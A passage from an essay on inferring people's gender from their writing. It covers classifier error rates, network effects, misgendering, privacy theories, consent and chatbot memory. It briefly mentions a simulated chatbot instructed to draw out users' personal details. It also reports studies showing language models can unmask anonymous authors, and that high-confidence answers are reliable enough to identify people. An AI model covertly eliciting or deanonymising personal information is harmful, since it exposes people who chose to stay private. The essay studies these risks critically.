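| Heterosexual | 5% |
| Not heterosexual | 18% |
| Cisgender | 6% |
| Not cisgender | 40% |

Some of the counts behind these percentages do not add up to the group totals. The paper lists 599 correct and 52 incorrect labels for 637 cisgender people. The 52 is probably a mistake for 38, which is the difference between 637 and 599, matches the 6% error rate the paper reports, and equals the total number of errors among women and men. The paper also lists 240 correct and 50 incorrect labels for 269 LGBTQ+ participants, and this discrepancy has no obvious correction.

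The gap between women and men is less certain than the gap between cisgender people and others. Some of the people counted as women or men identified as neither, so the paper seems to have grouped them by sex. Without them, the error rates fall to 8% and 4%. When the researchers considered sex, sexual orientation and gender expression together, only gender expression still clearly predicted errors.

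The results are also weak evidence about inferring gender from text. X tells users that it bases the label on "your profile and activity", which could include a name, a picture or the accounts someone follows, and the code is not public. Some participants may have forgotten that they once gave X a gender, in which case X did not infer the label. An earlier pilot survey of Twitter users, *A little bird told me your gender* (Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021), found that the platform had misgendered nearly 20% of them.

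Finding the label on a computer took five steps: clicking "More", "Settings and Privacy", "Your Account" and "Account Information", then entering a password. The researchers found no way to reach it in the mobile app. Many participants were surprised that X had assigned them a gender, and one found it "weird" because they had never mentioned theirs.

Most participants said Twitter should not assume their gender. About a quarter were neutral, and roughly three quarters of the rest objected. People Twitter had mislabelled were more negative than others, especially about being unable to remove gender from their account. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues report that those with a correct label were mostly indifferent to it.

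### How a small group disappears into an average

Suppose gravelpath's forum has 1,000 members, 970 of them cisgender, and the company's classifier makes errors at the rates in the X survey. It mislabels 6% of the cisgender members, or about 58 people, and 40% of the other 30, or 12 people. That makes about 70 errors, so the company can truthfully advertise 93% accuracy.

The advertised overall accuracy would fall only to 91% if the classifier got all 30 members of the smaller group wrong, and would rise to 94% if it got them all right. The company could gain about the same three percentage points by halving the error rate among cisgender members. An engineer whose only target is overall accuracy therefore has little reason to work on the smaller group.

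The remedy is to report error rates separately for each group, but to do this the company would have to ask members whether they are transgender or non-binary, which some may not want to tell a home-repair forum. And with only 30 people, a few different answers would change the error rate substantially.

### Misclassified writers and their friends

Bamman and colleagues found that the remaining errors follow a social pattern rather than being random noise.

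Their data came from 14,464 American Twitter users and about 9 million tweets from the first half of 2011. A classifier using the 10,000 most common words and symbols matched the gender of the users' names 88% of the time. The researchers counted two users as friends only if each had publicly addressed the other, at least two weeks apart.

People whom the classifier got wrong had proportionally fewer friends of their own gender. On average, 58% of a woman's connections were women. The figure was 77% for the tenth of women whose writing looked most typically female to the classifier, and 40% for the tenth whose writing looked least so. Men's networks were 67% male on average, 78% for the tenth whose writing looked most typically male, and 49% for the tenth whose writing looked least so.

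Mistakes in the labels could produce some of this, but probably not enough to explain the result. If a man uses an account with a woman's name, his writing and his friends will both look atypical for a woman. Suppose one in six of the people labeled as women in that last tenth were really men with typical male networks, which are 33% female. The group's average would then fall from 58% to about 54%, but it actually fell to 40%. Most names in the data were also strongly associated with one gender.

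The researchers favor the explanation that people adapt their language to their audience. Shared interests could also be responsible, since someone who follows a male-dominated sport will learn its vocabulary and get to know other fans. The study can't separate these explanations, but under either one the classifier's output depends on a person's social circle as well as their gender.

Gravelpath may be in this position. If she is a woman who has spent two years discussing damp with builders, she is more likely than most women to be labelled "male". So are women in engineering or other fields where most colleagues are men. If a company used such labels to decide who sees advertisements for engineering jobs, it would tend to misclassify the women already in the field.

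Bamman and colleagues also sorted the users into 20 groups by vocabulary, without using gender. Women overall used fewer dictionary words than men. But the group with the largest share of women (90%) used more dictionary words than the average man. Its most characteristic word was "hubs", short for husband, and its members may have been older. Women write in several distinct ways, some of which contradict the average for women. The researchers warn that an analysis which begins with two categories becomes "a house of mirrors", because its results could never show that assuming two categories was a mistake.

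### Whether better accuracy would solve the problem

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) argues that no amount of training data, however varied, would fix software that infers gender. Keyes examined 58 papers on software that recognises gender from faces and found that 95% treated gender as having exactly two categories. Some researchers had since added transgender people to their training data. Keyes thinks this misses the point, because the existence of transgender people shows that self-knowledge, not anyone else's judgement, determines a person's gender. On this view, a system that assigns gender from outside, without consent, rests on a false premise even if its answers are usually right.

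Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham heard similar objections when they interviewed 13 transgender people, three of whom worked in technology, for *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* Several rejected the idea that outward features could identify a gender, and one said that adding more categories would not help. None of the 13 could think of a way the software would benefit the people companies would use it on.

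Both studies mainly concern faces and bodies, but the argument also applies to text, because guessing gender from pronouns and punctuation is still guessing from outside. However, people sometimes state their gender in what they write, and Keyes accepts software that looks for such statements. Keyes suggests that researchers instead search profiles for the pronouns people give or for words such as "enby", an informal term for non-binary. If gravelpath had written "as a woman who does her own plumbing", a program that found the phrase would be relying on what she said about herself.

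The company could reply that it never claimed to know gravelpath's identity, and that the label only predicts which box gravelpath would tick if asked. Such a prediction is coherent and can be accurate, so I think this reply answers the objection that the whole project rests on a mistake about gender. But it doesn't explain why the company didn't simply ask. It also works only as long as the company treats the label as a prediction, which stops when someone in marketing opens the account, reads "Gender: female" and takes it as fact.

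Keyes also questions whether designers need gender at all. An advertiser generally wants to know what someone will buy, and gender is only a rough guide to that. Gravelpath's two years of posts about damp walls are a better reason to show them an advertisement for damp-proof paint than any gender label.

### Counting people without labelling them

Coarse gender labels are easiest to justify in research that needs only totals. Suppose 400 of 1,000 journal authors are women, and a name-based tool mislabels 7% of the women and 2% of the men, as genderize.io roughly did. It labels 28 women as men and 12 men as women. Forty labels are wrong, but the errors partly cancel, so the tool counts 384 women instead of 400. A researcher who has measured the error rates in a survey can correct most of the remaining difference. Researchers can then use the total to check whether journals publish fewer women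 than expected, given how many women have doctorates, without reporting a label for any individual author.

Researchers can also estimate the total numbers of women and men without labeling individuals. If 77% of people called Leslie in the reference records are women, a tool that labels individuals will label every Leslie a woman and be wrong about 23% of them. A researcher can instead count each Leslie as 0.77 of a woman and 0.23 of a man.

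Estimating the number of women from first names works only if the people in the study resemble those in the records used to link names to gender. Lockhart and colleagues note that women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association but 83% of its section on sex and gender. Someone named Leslie in that section is more likely to be a woman than the records suggest, so the estimate would be too low. The method also leaves out non-binary people.

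A guessed gender is sometimes the right measure. To find out whether reviewers treat authors with female-sounding names worse, a researcher needs to know how reviewers perceive the names, and the authors' own identities may be irrelevant. Bamman and colleagues used coarse labels to study only overall trends, warning that the labels would be wrong for some individuals. They used those trends to show what is wrong with treating gender as a simple binary.

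The defence weakens when researchers use the label to explain what happens to individuals. If researchers study whether journals reject more papers by women, and the tool has labelled 43% of the Chinese women as men, they may confuse the effects of gender with those of ethnicity. The defence also doesn't help the company that runs gravelpath's forum, because the company attached its label to a person.

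### What misgendering does to people

Misgendering means assigning someone a gender that is not theirs. There is fairly good evidence that being misgendered by other people is harmful. Keyes cites research linking it to lower self-esteem and a stronger sense of social stigma, and Lockhart and colleagues cite work that associates it with poorer health. Much of this evidence is correlational, and transgender people who are often misgendered may also face other mistreatment. Still, hearing the wrong pronoun for years probably does some harm.

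Software can do something similar when the label becomes visible, for instance when an email begins "Dear Sir" or a chatbot overrides the gender a user has stated. Keyes imagines a billboard that switches to advertising dresses as a transgender man walks up to it. Nobody feels insulted by a database entry they don't know about, so a hidden label can harm people only through how the company treats them because of it, or if they find out later.

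Hamidi and colleagues asked their interviewees to compare misgendering by software with misgendering by a person. Seven thought the software would be worse, three about the same, and three better. Some in the first group said that a computer's classification would seem more objective, or that they could at least correct a person. Those who minded the software less tended to blame the machine or its designers. Lockhart and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people find misgendering more harmful when it comes from algorithms, but 13 interviews can't support that claim, particularly as most of the situations were imagined.

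The X survey is larger and concerns real labels, but it measured disapproval rather than distress. Several of the comments it quotes about harm come from people worried about others. One wrote that they were not transgender but could imagine the label being "quite harmful" to someone who was. The label could annoy cisgender people too. X had labelled one participant male, and she wondered whether this was because she posted about research and politics, and said it felt almost sexist.

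There is good evidence that people object to wrong labels, and reasonable evidence that repeated misgendering by other people hurts. The evidence that a wrong label in an advertising profile harms someone's wellbeing is weak. None of these studies measured people's wellbeing before and after they discovered such a label.

Even where the law gives people a right to correct a wrong label, they may have to tell the company their actual gender to do so. A transgender member who had kept that private would have to disclose it or leave the wrong label in place.

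## Whether inferring gender invades privacy

A wrong label gives gravelpath an obvious reason to complain. But gravelpath might object just as strongly to a correct one, because the company has found out something gravelpath never told it. The argument that this can violate privacy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have a claim over who learns certain facts about them.
2. A reliable inference gives someone such a fact.
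3. People who publish a text keep their claim over facts that others can infer from it.
4. Therefore, inferring a fact from a published text can violate the writer's privacy.

The argument that guessing a stranger's gender wrongs the stranger need not apply to every guess. How many guesses it covers depends on how well each premise holds up against the objections to it.

### Whether gender is private

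In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, Rumbold and Wilson (2018) use an account by the philosopher Andrei Marmor. In this account, the right to privacy protects people's interest in reasonable control over how they present themselves to different audiences. Gravelpath may want to appear to builders as a competent amateur, and to a sister as someone close to tears over a wet cellar. Deciding whether to appear on a forum as a woman, a man or neither is a similar choice.

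People guess each other's gender all the time, though, and a shop assistant who says "madam" has not invaded anyone's privacy. Rumbold and Wilson can explain why, because they think a duty lapses when nobody could keep it. If a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a chef and then serves a bad coq au vin, the guests can't help drawing a conclusion about the claim. Most face-to-face guesses about gender are just as hard to avoid. A company that trains a classifier and runs it over two years of posts could easily have chosen not to, so this exception doesn't cover it.

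Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers another explanation of the difference. As Rumbold and Wilson summarise it, privacy norms apply in public as well as at home. They depend on the type of information, the roles of the people who share it, receive it and are described by it, and the terms on which it is shared. The plumber who comes to look at the cellar learns gravelpath's gender at the front door, and no norm forbids it. If the forum company works out the same fact to sell advertising, the recipient and the terms have changed. Someone can therefore be open about their gender in the street and still object to the label. The theory is less helpful where norms are unsettled, and it is hard to say what members of a home-repair forum expect from software that most of them have never heard of.

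A harder objection is that most people do not hide their gender. Rumbold and Wilson limit the duty to information that others have reason to think was private and that the person would want to keep private. Their main example is Annabel, a famous actress who posts her DNA online to promote medical research. She doesn't realise experts can tell from it that she has a rare genetic disorder. A researcher who tells the newspapers about the disorder violates her privacy, but one who reveals her eye colour does not, because he has no reason to think she would mind. For most people, gender is closer to eye colour than to a disorder. If a member's profile shows a photograph and a first name, inferring their gender with a program probably doesn't invade their privacy.

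People who don't hide their gender may still mind when a company infers it. In the survey of X users by Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, most participants said the platform should not assume their gender, and presumably few of them were hiding it. Rumbold and Wilson also warn against inferring people's wishes from the majority's norms. Their example is a photograph of a married Orthodox Jewish woman with her hair down, which most people in an English village would think harmless. Suppose 2% of the forum's 1,000 members conceal their gender on purpose. Someone who guesses one member's gender can reasonably assume that the member won't mind, but a company that labels everyone should expect to include about twenty people who do. A neutral username with a blank gender field is a fair hint as to who they are.

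### Whether a probability is enough

Someone who reads gravelpath's passport learns gravelpath's gender, whereas the company has only a number, 91%, which could be wrong. *Don't Look* (Munch, 2021), a dissertation on the morality of privacy, examines inferences of this kind. On the forum, the inference is that most members who write like this are women and gravelpath writes like this, so gravelpath is probably a woman. Such evidence can justify a high credence, the philosophical term for a degree of confidence, but it may not justify simply believing the conclusion.

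Munch replies by checking whether the reasons privacy violations are wrong still apply when someone gains only a credence. One reason he defends is the fear of what others will do with the information. For a man who wants to harass women on a forum, 91% confidence is enough. People also lose some control over how they present themselves, since readers who think gravelpath is very probably a woman will treat gravelpath accordingly. Munch concludes that there is no principled reason to treat statistical inference differently from, say, X-raying someone's safe, and he calls the interest at stake "credal privacy". The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff uses the term "predictive privacy" for protection against such predictions, which draw on data about many other people.

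This answers the objection for confident, well-founded predictions, but many predictions of gender are neither. If four in five members are men, the probability that gravelpath is a woman is 20% before anyone reads a single post. A well-founded score of 91% would change that estimate a lot, but the company would learn almost nothing from a score of 25%. The language models that guessed the gender of European politicians from their speeches did only one to six percentage points better than always answering "male", so the politicians have little reason to object that the models discovered something private. More accurate software therefore strengthens the privacy objection, even though it weakens the complaint about wrong labels.

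Judith Jarvis Thomson raised a more radical objection in an influential 1975 article on privacy. She held that people can violate privacy by looking or listening, but never by merely knowing something. Munch disputes this in another part of the dissertation, but admits that his argument relies on controversial claims about how far people control their beliefs. The company's case doesn't depend on who is right, because the company did more than know something when it collected the posts, ran a program on them and stored the result.

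### Whether posting gives up the claim

The company can also point out that it used only posts that anyone can read. This argument fits the usual view of a privacy breach, in which a secret gets out, and computer scientists have mostly studied breaches of that kind. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92% dealt with models that repeat their training data or with cryptographic protection for chats. The remaining 8% covered attribute inference and two other risks.

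Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, made the same argument as the company in 2014, when it launched an app called Radar. The app read the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed and alerted the subscriber if someone seemed to be in distress. Samaritans didn't tell the people whose tweets it analysed or ask for their consent, and said privacy was "not an issue" because the tweets were public. A petition against the app appeared within days, and Radar went offline for good nine days after its launch. The public anger shows that many people reject the charity's reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the app violated anyone's rights, and Rumbold and Wilson leave that question open.

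In the classic defence of that reasoning, Thomson wrote that someone who leaves a picture where visitors can hardly miss it has waived the right to keep it private, even if they left it there by accident. Rumbold and Wilson add that the same logic would cover anything a visitor could infer from the picture. They reply that people can waive a right only on purpose. If someone sends a salacious email to the wrong address, the recipient still shouldn't read it or pass it on. Annabel chose to publish her DNA but not her illness, so she keeps her claim over the illness. By the same reasoning, gravelpath chose to publish a question about damp and keeps a claim over what the pronouns in it reveal.

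Rumbold and Wilson accept that, on this view, even some everyday deductions infringe the right to privacy. If Sherlock Holmes meets Annabel at a party and deduces her illness from her stories, he infringes her right as soon as he tries to work it out. So does someone who works out from remarks at dinner that their sister has lost her job, if they know she wants to keep it quiet. But Rumbold and Wilson allow that other considerations can justify an infringement. For example, telling the family about the sister's job may be right if the family can then help her.

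Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, finds the opposite view more plausible. His "Inference Principle" holds that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, Jones often tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, has trained a model on public data that links this type of truck to voting Republican. He uses it to infer how Jones votes, which Jones would rather he didn't know. Mainz sees no violation, because Jones volunteered the facts about the truck, the data were public, and Tim was free to combine them. If every step was legitimate, he argues, it is hard to see how the result could be illegitimate. He adds that if inference alone could violate a right, then having a thought could too.

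The point about thoughts applies better to Tim than to a company, since running a classifier on a thousand members is an action. The point about steps is also weaker than it looks. A neighbour may glance out of the window, but if he spends two years writing down every time gravelpath leaves the house, gravelpath has good reason to object, even though the neighbour was entitled to each glance.

Mainz's principle also covers only information that someone obtained legitimately. He is willing to concede that companies may have obtained much of their data illegitimately. He also suggests that someone may be obtaining information by deception if they ask innocent-looking questions knowing that the answers will reveal something the other person wants to hide. By this standard, the simulated chatbot that Staab and colleagues instructed to draw out users' personal details would be obtaining them illegitimately.

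The remaining disagreement is about whether permission to have information includes permission to do anything with it. Rumbold and Wilson compare this to a neighbour who has a key to the garden so that he can water the flowers. The key also gives him access to the swimming pool, but he may not swim in it. Gravelpath gave the company posts to show to other members, and the company used them to build a profile. Mainz is most convincing about a reader who draws a conclusion and keeps it to themselves. The swimming pool comparison seems to fit better when a company draws such conclusions systematically and for money. Whether gravelpath agreed to profiling by accepting the forum's terms is a separate question about consent.

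### Four cases

Suppose a woman joins a gaming forum where members harass women. She calls herself "kestrel" and never mentions her gender. The argument applies fully to her because she has taken trouble to hide her gender from these readers. A member who pastes her posts into a chatbot to find out her gender has every reason to think she would object, so he violates her privacy even if he tells nobody. Another member might realise she is a woman from a chance remark, without trying to find out. He has done nothing wrong so far, but Rumbold and Wilson hold that people who can't avoid learning something can usually still avoid spreading it. If he announces her gender on the forum, he violates her privacy too.

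A transgender woman may be completely open about being a woman, as most people are about their gender, and still keep her gender history private. Someone could expose it by comparing the gender she states with the one a classifier infers and treating a mismatch as a clue, but a mismatch would be very poor evidence. In the earlier example of a forum with 1,000 members, the classifier mislabelled 58 cisgender members and 12 others, so at least 58 of the 70 suspicions would be false. A language model with her complete posts might do better, for instance by connecting an old remark about a boys' school with a recent one about a hormone prescription. She published both remarks, but years apart and to different readers, and she did not publish the conclusion. She may also have told friends or a support group, but under contextual integrity that doesn't entitle an employer to know. Of the four cases,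 this one probably involves the most sensitive information. The legal definitions that determine how strictly the law protects it come later.

The third case is a confident but wrong guess. If gravelpath is a man, the company has a score of 91% for something false. A common view in philosophy is that people lose privacy only when others learn the truth about them, and Mainz finds it strange to say that a false belief about someone violates their privacy. In Munch's example, others learn that a man is almost certainly not gay, but he is. One could say that he has lost no privacy, because the evidence misleads them, or that he has lost some, because they have learned something true about the probabilities. Munch leaves the question open.

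It may be better to look at what the company did than at what it concluded. In another paper, Munch proposes that privacy rights protect people against certain forms of inquiry. The company ran the same program on gravelpath as on everyone else, and it couldn't know in advance which answers would be right. A burglar who opens a safe and finds it empty has still broken into it. On this view, a man the program labels wrongly has the same complaint about prying as a woman it labels correctly. He also has a complaint about being misgendered, which is separate from privacy.

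The last case is a guess that nobody reads or uses. While a language model answers a question about damp, the numbers inside it might encode that the user is probably a woman. If this doesn't change the answer and the numbers disappear when the conversation ends, nobody has learned anything or treated the user differently, so it is hard to find a violation. Someone could have extracted the guess, but that possibility isn't enough. Thomson made a similar point about X-ray devices, arguing that merely owning one doesn't violate privacy, though using it does.

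The answer changes if the company saves the guess. Munch discusses PRISM, a surveillance programme in which the US National Security Agency collected people's data but mostly did not examine it. He thinks this could plausibly violate their rights even though the agency learned no facts about them. A stored gender label that nobody has read is similar, because the company produced it for later use and an employee or a hacker can read it at any time. If the guess changes the model's response, the model has used it even if no person ever sees it.

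### People who wrote nothing

The studies so far infer a person's gender from their own writing. But people also write differently depending on whom they are addressing. *Writer Profiling Without the Writer's Text*, by Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, tested whether the tweets a person receives reveal their gender. The researchers found Twitter users whose profiles stated or implied a gender, for example with "she/her" or "father to two girls", and kept those who had received at least 100 tweets. They then trained classifiers on different sets of tweets and tested them on users held out from training.

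| Text given to the classifier | Score for gender |
|---|---|
| None (always the more common gender) | 68.4 |
| The user's own tweets | 70.4 |
| Tweets by the user's friends, to anyone | 71.6 |
| Tweets addressed to the user | 77.6 |

Incoming tweets were clearly the most useful for inferring gender. One obvious reason is that people call each other "bro" or "ladies", and a subtler one is that tweets to women contain more emotion words.

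Jurgens and colleagues label these scores macro F1, but always giving the same answer cannot score above 50 on that measure. The scores are probably for men alone, since always answering "male" would then give about 69. The classifier also did surprisingly badly on users' own tweets, for which other systems have reached 80% to 85% accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that incoming messages reveal gender, but weaker evidence that they generally reveal more than a person's own writing does.

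In *Recipient Profiling*, Bórquez, Keller and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in transcripts of telephone calls, film dialogue and journalists' questions to tennis players. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time, and made sure that no recipient appeared in both the training and the test texts. Three language models of an older type beat chance on all three collections. When the researchers trained a model on one collection and tested it on another, accuracy mostly fell to between 51% and 58%, so much of what the models had learned was specific to one setting. On average, the models were nearly 7% more accurate for female recipients than for male ones. Because film dialogue is invented, a model that predicts a character's gender from the lines addressed to her has learned how screenwriters think people talk to women.

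These results matter for the privacy argument because the recipient has published nothing. Thomson argued that there was no violation because people give up their claim through something they do, such as leaving a picture on a table. Someone who only receives messages has done nothing like that, and a friend who writes "thanks, ladies" can't give up the claim for her. Mainz's principle still covers this case, because it depends only on whether the company obtained the messages legitimately. If Gravelpath deleted every post, two years of other people's replies would still be on the forum, and if one of them included "she's right about the gutter", the company could infer Gravelpath's gender without a classifier.

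### Naming the author

Software can also infer a writer's gender by identifying the writer. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave leading language models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no writing samples for comparison.

The largest test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews by 3,342 researchers, written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote them had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Only one member of the team, who had been a programme co-chair of the conference, had access to the reviews and ran the tests. Claude Fable 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer 55% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier,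 was right 49% of the time, and the one open model in the test was right 5% of the time. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers to choose from, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%.

The models also identified accounts that don't use real names. Fable 5.2 gave the correct username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, and it named 26% of the 860 users at least once. On the public texts, which included the Reddit comments, its answers were right 87% of the time when it reported confidence of 25% or more. Someone who wants to identify people can therefore ignore the low-confidence answers and rely on the rest.

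Success depended heavily on how much of the author's writing the model had probably seen in training. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same subreddit over the previous year, 13% for those with 1 to 50 posts, and 2% for those with none. Desai and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they gave the model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with them from 0 to 3. It identified none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, but 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3. Longer reasoning raised accuracy for Reddit accounts it rated as only a little familiar, from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest.

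Most people are therefore much safer than the figure of 55% suggests. ICML reviewers are researchers who have usually published under their own names, but few members of a home-repair forum have. The Reddit test also linked comments only to accounts, not to the people behind them. If gravelpath posted an unsigned comment elsewhere, a model might at most recognise it as gravelpath's.

The prompts in these tests did not ask about gender, but someone who has a writer's name can usually find out the writer's gender. Many researchers have a staff page or a news article that refers to them as "he" or "she", and a first name alone is often enough, though guessing from it brings the same errors that name-based tools make. A username like "gravelpath" reveals nothing by itself, but it leads to everything else the account has posted, where a single phrase like "as a woman" would reveal the writer's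 gender.

A model can also recognise a writer in this way when she has been careful about what the text itself reveals. Suppose a woman signs her papers but reviews other people's anonymously, so that authors she criticises can't retaliate. Even if she keeps every hint of gender out of a review, a model could still identify her from her papers, which are online. She chose to put her name on those papers, but under the conference's rules nobody involved was supposed to know who wrote the review.

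## Whether people can consent to being inferred about

When gravelpath joined the forum, the sign-up page had a box to tick. Ticking it meant accepting terms that allowed the company to analyse members' posts "to personalise the service". The company can argue that gravelpath therefore agreed to the gender label. If that is right, much of the privacy complaint no longer holds, because consent can make an action permissible that would otherwise wrong someone, as when a patient lets a surgeon operate.

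Consent has this effect only under certain conditions. The person must know roughly what they are agreeing to, must be able to refuse at a bearable cost, and must be able to withdraw later. (Consent is also a legal basis for using personal data under the GDPR, whose own tests come later.)

### What a ticked box covers

Of the conditions for consent, the box meets knowledge least well. Few people who read "personalise the service" would expect a program to guess their gender from their pronouns. A longer notice might not help much. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, describe a "transparency paradox" in which a notice simple enough to digest leaves out the details that matter, and one that includes them would confuse even sophisticated users. They add that new products often depend on uses of data that nobody anticipated. The forum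 company may have bought its classifier a year after gravelpath joined, in which case no notice at sign-up could have mentioned it.

Gravelpath could have refused by not joining the home-repair forum, and would have lost little, since there are other places to ask about damp. Someone whose support group meets on a single platform would lose much more by staying away. In both cases, users must accept or reject the terms as a whole, so they cannot agree to have their posts displayed but refuse to have them analysed.

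People can withdraw consent only up to a point. Gravelpath can close the account, but the terms may let the company keep the gender label. If the company has already trained a classifier on gravelpath's posts, deleting them does not change the classifier's weights.

The ticked box is therefore good evidence that gravelpath agreed to let the company store the posts and show them to other members, but poor evidence that gravelpath agreed to a gender label.

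### Whether people can tell what their writing reveals

People may not need a notice if they can see for themselves what a text gives away. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they can, with 240 adults in the United States. ("PII" means personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers.) Each participant read four short, artificially generated comments. The researchers chose comments that each revealed one of eight attributes, including age, occupation and sex, and asked participants how likely a language model was to infer each of the eight.

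Participants spotted the revealed attribute 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Sex was among the attributes they spotted 42% to 50% of the time. Participants averaged 0.58 on a second score, which also gave credit for ruling out the seven attributes that a comment did not reveal. That is also weak, because answering "very unlikely" to every question would have scored 0.50.

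The researchers then told participants which attribute each comment revealed and asked them to hide it without changing the meaning. Only 28% of the rewrites stopped a language model from inferring the attribute. On the same task, 50% of ChatGPT's rewrites succeeded. Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal details, succeeded with 24% on one setting and 12% on another, counting only the comments in which it found something to replace.

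Most participants reworded a comment but left the clue in place. In one comment, a man said he had taken up acting although drama clubs usually have more women. A participant scrambled the sentence until it was barely readable but kept the words "women", "drama" and "stereotypes", and the model still inferred that the writer was male. Wang and colleagues examined 124 rewrites and found that replacing a detail with something vaguer worked in 67% of cases, compared with 37% for paraphrasing. They deliberately picked similar numbers of successes and failures, so these percentages are useful only for comparing strategies.

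The test was in some ways easier than real life, because participants knew the study was about inference and, when rewriting, knew what to hide. But the comments were not about them, and people might try harder to protect their own secrets.

The study is strong evidence that people can't protect themselves by watching what they write, but weaker evidence that they can't consent, because people can consent without predicting each inference. Patients, for example, consent to anaesthesia without knowing how it works. Gravelpath could have learned most of what matters from a sentence such as "we use software to guess your gender from your posts", which the company could easily have put next to the box.

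### Who decides what a chatbot remembers

The question of control is more pressing when a chatbot has a memory, because it can carry information about a person from one conversation into the next. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT's memory feature in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a paper for the ACM Web Conference. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who requested their own data from OpenAI and donated it. The histories of 65 of them contained 2,050 memory entries in total, roughly one for every eleven messages in the conversations where entries appeared.

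The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". They found such a request for 84 entries, or 4%, and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. The search could have missed requests that were worded differently, so 96% may be slightly too high. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a larger study with a similar result, examined the histories of 1,057 people from the same four countries as Zaman and Garimella's study. It allowed for misspellings and for requests in several languages, and found that more than 95% of entries had no explicit request behind them.

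Nobody requested the entries counted in the 96%, but users might have accepted some of them if asked. OpenAI told users in its documentation that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, and users could review and delete them. Some users were probably glad not to have to repeat themselves. The figure shows that users rarely decided what went into the memory, but not whether they had agreed to the feature as a whole.

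Most entries stayed close to what people had written. Dash and colleagues had a language model compare the entries with each user's history. The model rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files, which the model was not given. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

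The study did not measure how often ChatGPT inferred gender, but one of its examples may be a case of this. A user asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, and the resulting entry said the user wanted to improve "his" energy levels. The part of the request quoted in the paper doesn't mention gender. The user may have stated it earlier, or ChatGPT may have guessed. Someone reading the entry could not tell which, and might not notice the pronoun.

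Dash and colleagues counted entries in ChatGPT's list of saved memories, but the product has since changed. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a system that relies much less on that list, the technology news site Thurrott reported. OpenAI's announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that draws on many past conversations and keeps revising what ChatGPT remembers, without depending on requests. An early version had supplemented the saved list since April 2025. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct it, or return to the older list where that option is available.

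The 96% figure therefore describes a design that OpenAI has largely moved away from, but the new design gives users even less say over individual entries and makes them harder to check. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT remembers, and the list of sources below an answer may not show everything that influenced it. An inferred gender could therefore affect answers without appearing in either place.

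Withdrawing consent also takes some work. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a fact but does not delete its source. A memory that ChatGPT saved from a chat may remain after the user deletes the chat, and the chat remains if the user deletes only the memory. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete it everywhere it appears, including files and connected apps. Even then, OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. A user who knows this has real control, and can also use temporary chats, which create no memories. Someone who only turns memory off leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may draw on them again if the user turns it back on.

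### When other people's answers are enough

Suppose gravelpath understands all of this and leaves the gender field blank. The company can still train a classifier on the posts of members who filled in the field, then run it on gravelpath's posts. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the choice of a few people to disclose something lets the company infer it about everyone else.

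Their main example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which customers were pregnant. A small number had told the company by signing up for its baby shower registry. Analysts looked for distinctive patterns in what these women bought, then searched for the same patterns among other customers. If a pregnant woman avoided the registry, Target could still infer from her purchases that she was probably pregnant. Barocas and Nissenbaum conclude that one person's refusal matters less as the people who consent become a more representative sample.

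The disclosing group can be small. In *You Are Who You Know*, Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues (2010) studied the Facebook friendships of 1,220 undergraduates at Rice University. Their program started with a few students known to belong to the same residential college, which is roughly a dormitory, and kept adding students who had many friendships with the group. Given 20% of a college's members, it found over 80% of the rest, and more than 95% of the students it picked belonged to the college.

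The figure of 20% doesn't carry over to gender, though people sometimes cite this result as if it held for any attribute. The method depends on people with the attribute forming a tight circle of friends, as students in the same college do because they live and eat together. It failed for students' main subjects, and Mislove and colleagues name "sex: female" as an example of a group they would not expect to form such a circle.

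A person's gender can also be inferred from their friends' other friends. In *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, Altenburger and Ugander (2017) analysed Facebook networks at 97 American colleges and found that students had only a slight preference for friends of their own gender. But some students had mostly female friends and others mostly male friends, whatever their own gender. Suppose half the people in a network have 80% female friends, the other half have 80% male friends, and both halves contain equal numbers of women and men. Knowing that gravelpath's friend Sam is a man then doesn't help predict gravelpath's gender. But if four in five of Sam's other friends are women, there is an 80% chance that gravelpath is a woman. In the college networks, methods that used friends of friends predicted gender better than methods that used only friends.

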